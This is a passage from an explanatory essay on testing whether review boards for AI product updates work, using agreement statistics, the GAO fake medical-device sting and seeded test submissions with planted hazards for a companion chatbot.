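The last row is the weakest because overrides usually make predictions less accurate, even when nearly all of them raise the assessed risk. The argument for letting Carla add caution freely is that an unnecessary month at 5% does less damage than launching a harmful update to everyone. If she limits every launch, her judgment no longer separates risky updates from safe ones, and that should be visible in the log of overrides.

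### Is the review still working?

A review board's approval rate is a poor measure of how well it catches harmful updates. Suppose two boards each receive 100 updates, five of them harmful. If one board blocks the five harmful updates and the other blocks five at random, both have a 95% approval rate.

Counting the conditions that a board imposes is a little better, but a condition may only add a paragraph to a document. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, found a similar pattern at ICLR, a large AI conference where reviewers can flag papers for ethical concerns. They traced 446 papers that authors had withdrawn or the conference had rejected, and that later appeared elsewhere. In 217 cases, the authors had done nothing visible about the concern. In another 153, they had mainly changed how they wrote about it. Only 17% had changed their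 methods or procedures.

Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions afterwards. A product team could do the same with a promise to "monitor dependence closely". So it is more useful to compare the version the team submitted with the version users got, and count the updates in which the review changed the product. This count can also mislead, because a board might insist on needless changes.

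A company can also test whether reviewers agree by sending the same update to two panels that don't talk to each other. The AI conference NeurIPS did this with papers in 2014 and 2021. According to *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026), one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If two deployment panels disagreed that much about which updates to block, a product team's result would depend heavily on which panel it got.

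When most updates pass, two panels can agree often by chance. If each approves a random 95% of updates, they will agree about 90% of the time. A better measure of agreement uses only the updates that at least one panel blocked, or the ratings of each factor. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) separates the variation in research ratings into differences between the works and differences between the judges. With enough records, a company could do the same, and might find that Asha rates everything a point higher than Ben.

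High agreement isn't proof of quality either. Averaging removes random errors, but not a bias that all the reviewers share. Arbuzov gives a formula for how many independent reviewers a panel is worth when it comes to removing bias:

independent reviewers = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here k is the number of reviewers and ρ is the correlation between their biases. Twelve reviewers with a correlation of 0.9 are equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. The company needs cases where it already knows the right answer to find out whether the reviewers are agreeing on a wrong one.

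### A fake medical device

In 2008 and 2009 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested the ethics boards that review medical research on people. Its investigators made up a company, a device to help women heal after surgery, and a researcher with a forged CV and medical licence, then sent a vague trial plan to three independent boards (Kutz 2009, *Human Subjects Research*).

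The device matched several of the drug regulator's examples of devices that pose a significant risk. But the investigators told the first board that the regulator had already cleared it. The board didn't check, though a quick search of a public database would have turned up no such clearance. The board recorded in its minutes that the device was "probably very safe", asked for small changes, including a consent form in simpler language, and voted unanimously to approve the trial.

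The other two boards asked for so much information that the investigators gave up. One wanted the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan, and the other wanted the diagram on which the surgeon would record cuts. An employee of the second board later called the plan "junk", and a member of the third called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

The fake submission revealed how little checking the first board did. Ordinary records would not have shown this. The board met, kept minutes, imposed a condition and advertised a "triple check" for quality. It had also approved trials for major drug companies.

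The two careful boards also failed part of the test, since none of the three questioned the forged CV or licence. The test doesn't show how common such failures were, because GAO tested only three boards and picked ones with lighter paperwork. The one approval still shows that a board could approve a dangerous trial without checking a basic fact.

### Planting hazards in an AI review

A seeded case is a test submission with a known, planted hazard, and a company can use one to test its own reviewers. For the companion chatbot, it might work like this:

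1. Someone outside the review takes a real update and plants one hazard, such as a memory that carries over between two users of the same tablet.
2. That person writes down what will count as catching it. "Possible privacy concerns" won't count, but "it tells one user about another's plans" will.
3. A real product team submits the altered update among its normal ones.
4. The organiser records whether the reviewers noticed the hazard and whether they held back the update or required a change.
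5. The organiser tells the reviewers about the test and makes sure that the altered version can't reach users.

Both results in the fourth step matter, because a reviewer can notice a hazard, record it carefully and still rubber-stamp the update.

The company should also submit harmless versions for comparison, preferably to different reviewers. If a board objects to nine of ten seeded cases but also to eight of the ten harmless versions, its objections are little evidence that it can tell the two apart.

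Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, offer a starting point for writing such cases. They train reviewers with fictional projects that contain both obvious and less visible problems. For example, NeverAlone is an AI companion for families that might make children emotionally dependent and reuse data about the household's behaviour. Participants with a legal background quickly turned to privacy and discrimination, while many engineers began with technical robustness. Test cases should therefore include different kinds of hazards, because otherwise a panel of lawyers could score well by catching only privacy problems. Prégent and Grinbaum did not measure whether the training made anyone better at finding problems.

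### How many seeded cases are enough?

A short run of successes is weak evidence that a review works. If a review catches each hazard with probability p, it will catch n in a row with probability pⁿ. A review that catches only 70% of hazards would still catch five seeded cases in a row about 17% of the time.

We can also work backwards from a perfect score. The usual 95% lower bound is the catch rate at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

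lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

| Seeded cases, all caught | 95% lower bound on the catch rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

A review that catches all ten seeded hazards could still miss a quarter of such hazards overall. Showing that a review catches 95% of them would take 59 seeded cases, and few companies will run that many.

Seeded cases are much better at revealing a large drop in the catch rate. Suppose a review used to catch 90% of hazards, and the company investigates whenever reviewers catch six or fewer of ten seeded hazards. If the catch rate is still 90%, there is only about a 1% chance of a false alarm. If it has fallen to 50%, there is an 83% chance that the company will investigate.

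These calculations assume that the cases are independent and about as hard as real ones. The second assumption is doubtful, because whoever plants a hazard has to think of it first. A review could catch every planted privacy leak and still miss a kind of harm that nobody at the company has imagined. Planting hazards taken from other companies' incidents would help, particularly if the reviewers haven't heard of them.

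### Costs and objections

The chatbot's review might take each of the four reviewers ten hours, or 40 in total, besides the testing and the two-week wait. Ten seeded cases a year would add 400 hours. A company with hundreds of small updates could probably spare that time. At a company with five major launches a year, reviewers would spend two-thirds of their review time on seeded cases. That company could plant something smaller instead, such as one alarming conversation among the transcripts that reviewers read before a launch.

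Managers may see all this as an expense. Of the 17 people Hadley and colleagues interviewed, 13 mentioned tension between responsible AI and profit, and seven said people saw such oversight as costing money because it slowed development. Some also worried that responsible AI staff are among the first to lose their jobs, since nobody notices the harm they prevent. Seeded cases could help these teams show their value, because catching eight of ten planted hazards, for example, is better evidence of it than the number of forms processed.

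Staff may also feel that their employer is trying to trick them. The GAO test had severe consequences for Coast IRB, the board that approved the device. Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* reports that Coast announced the next month that it would close. Medical Device Daily reports that Coast had already described the test as an apparent sting that used false credentials and trial data.

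A company can make its own tests less threatening by telling reviewers beforehand that some submissions will contain planted hazards, and by reporting results for the whole team instead of naming individuals. A realistic test would leave out an awkward fact or describe the update too favourably. It doesn't need forged documents, because product teams are more likely to be too optimistic than to commit fraud.

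However, reviewers who expect tests may learn to recognise them. The GAO investigators communicated only online and by fax, because a phone call or site visit would have exposed them. Hiding a test inside a company is even harder, because reviewers know their colleagues and would be suspicious of a product with no team behind it, so a real team should submit the altered update and answer questions about it. The organiser can also ask reviewers afterwards which submissions they thought were fake. If they guess much better than chance, they may have been more careful with those submissions than with real ones, and the measured catch rate is probably too high.
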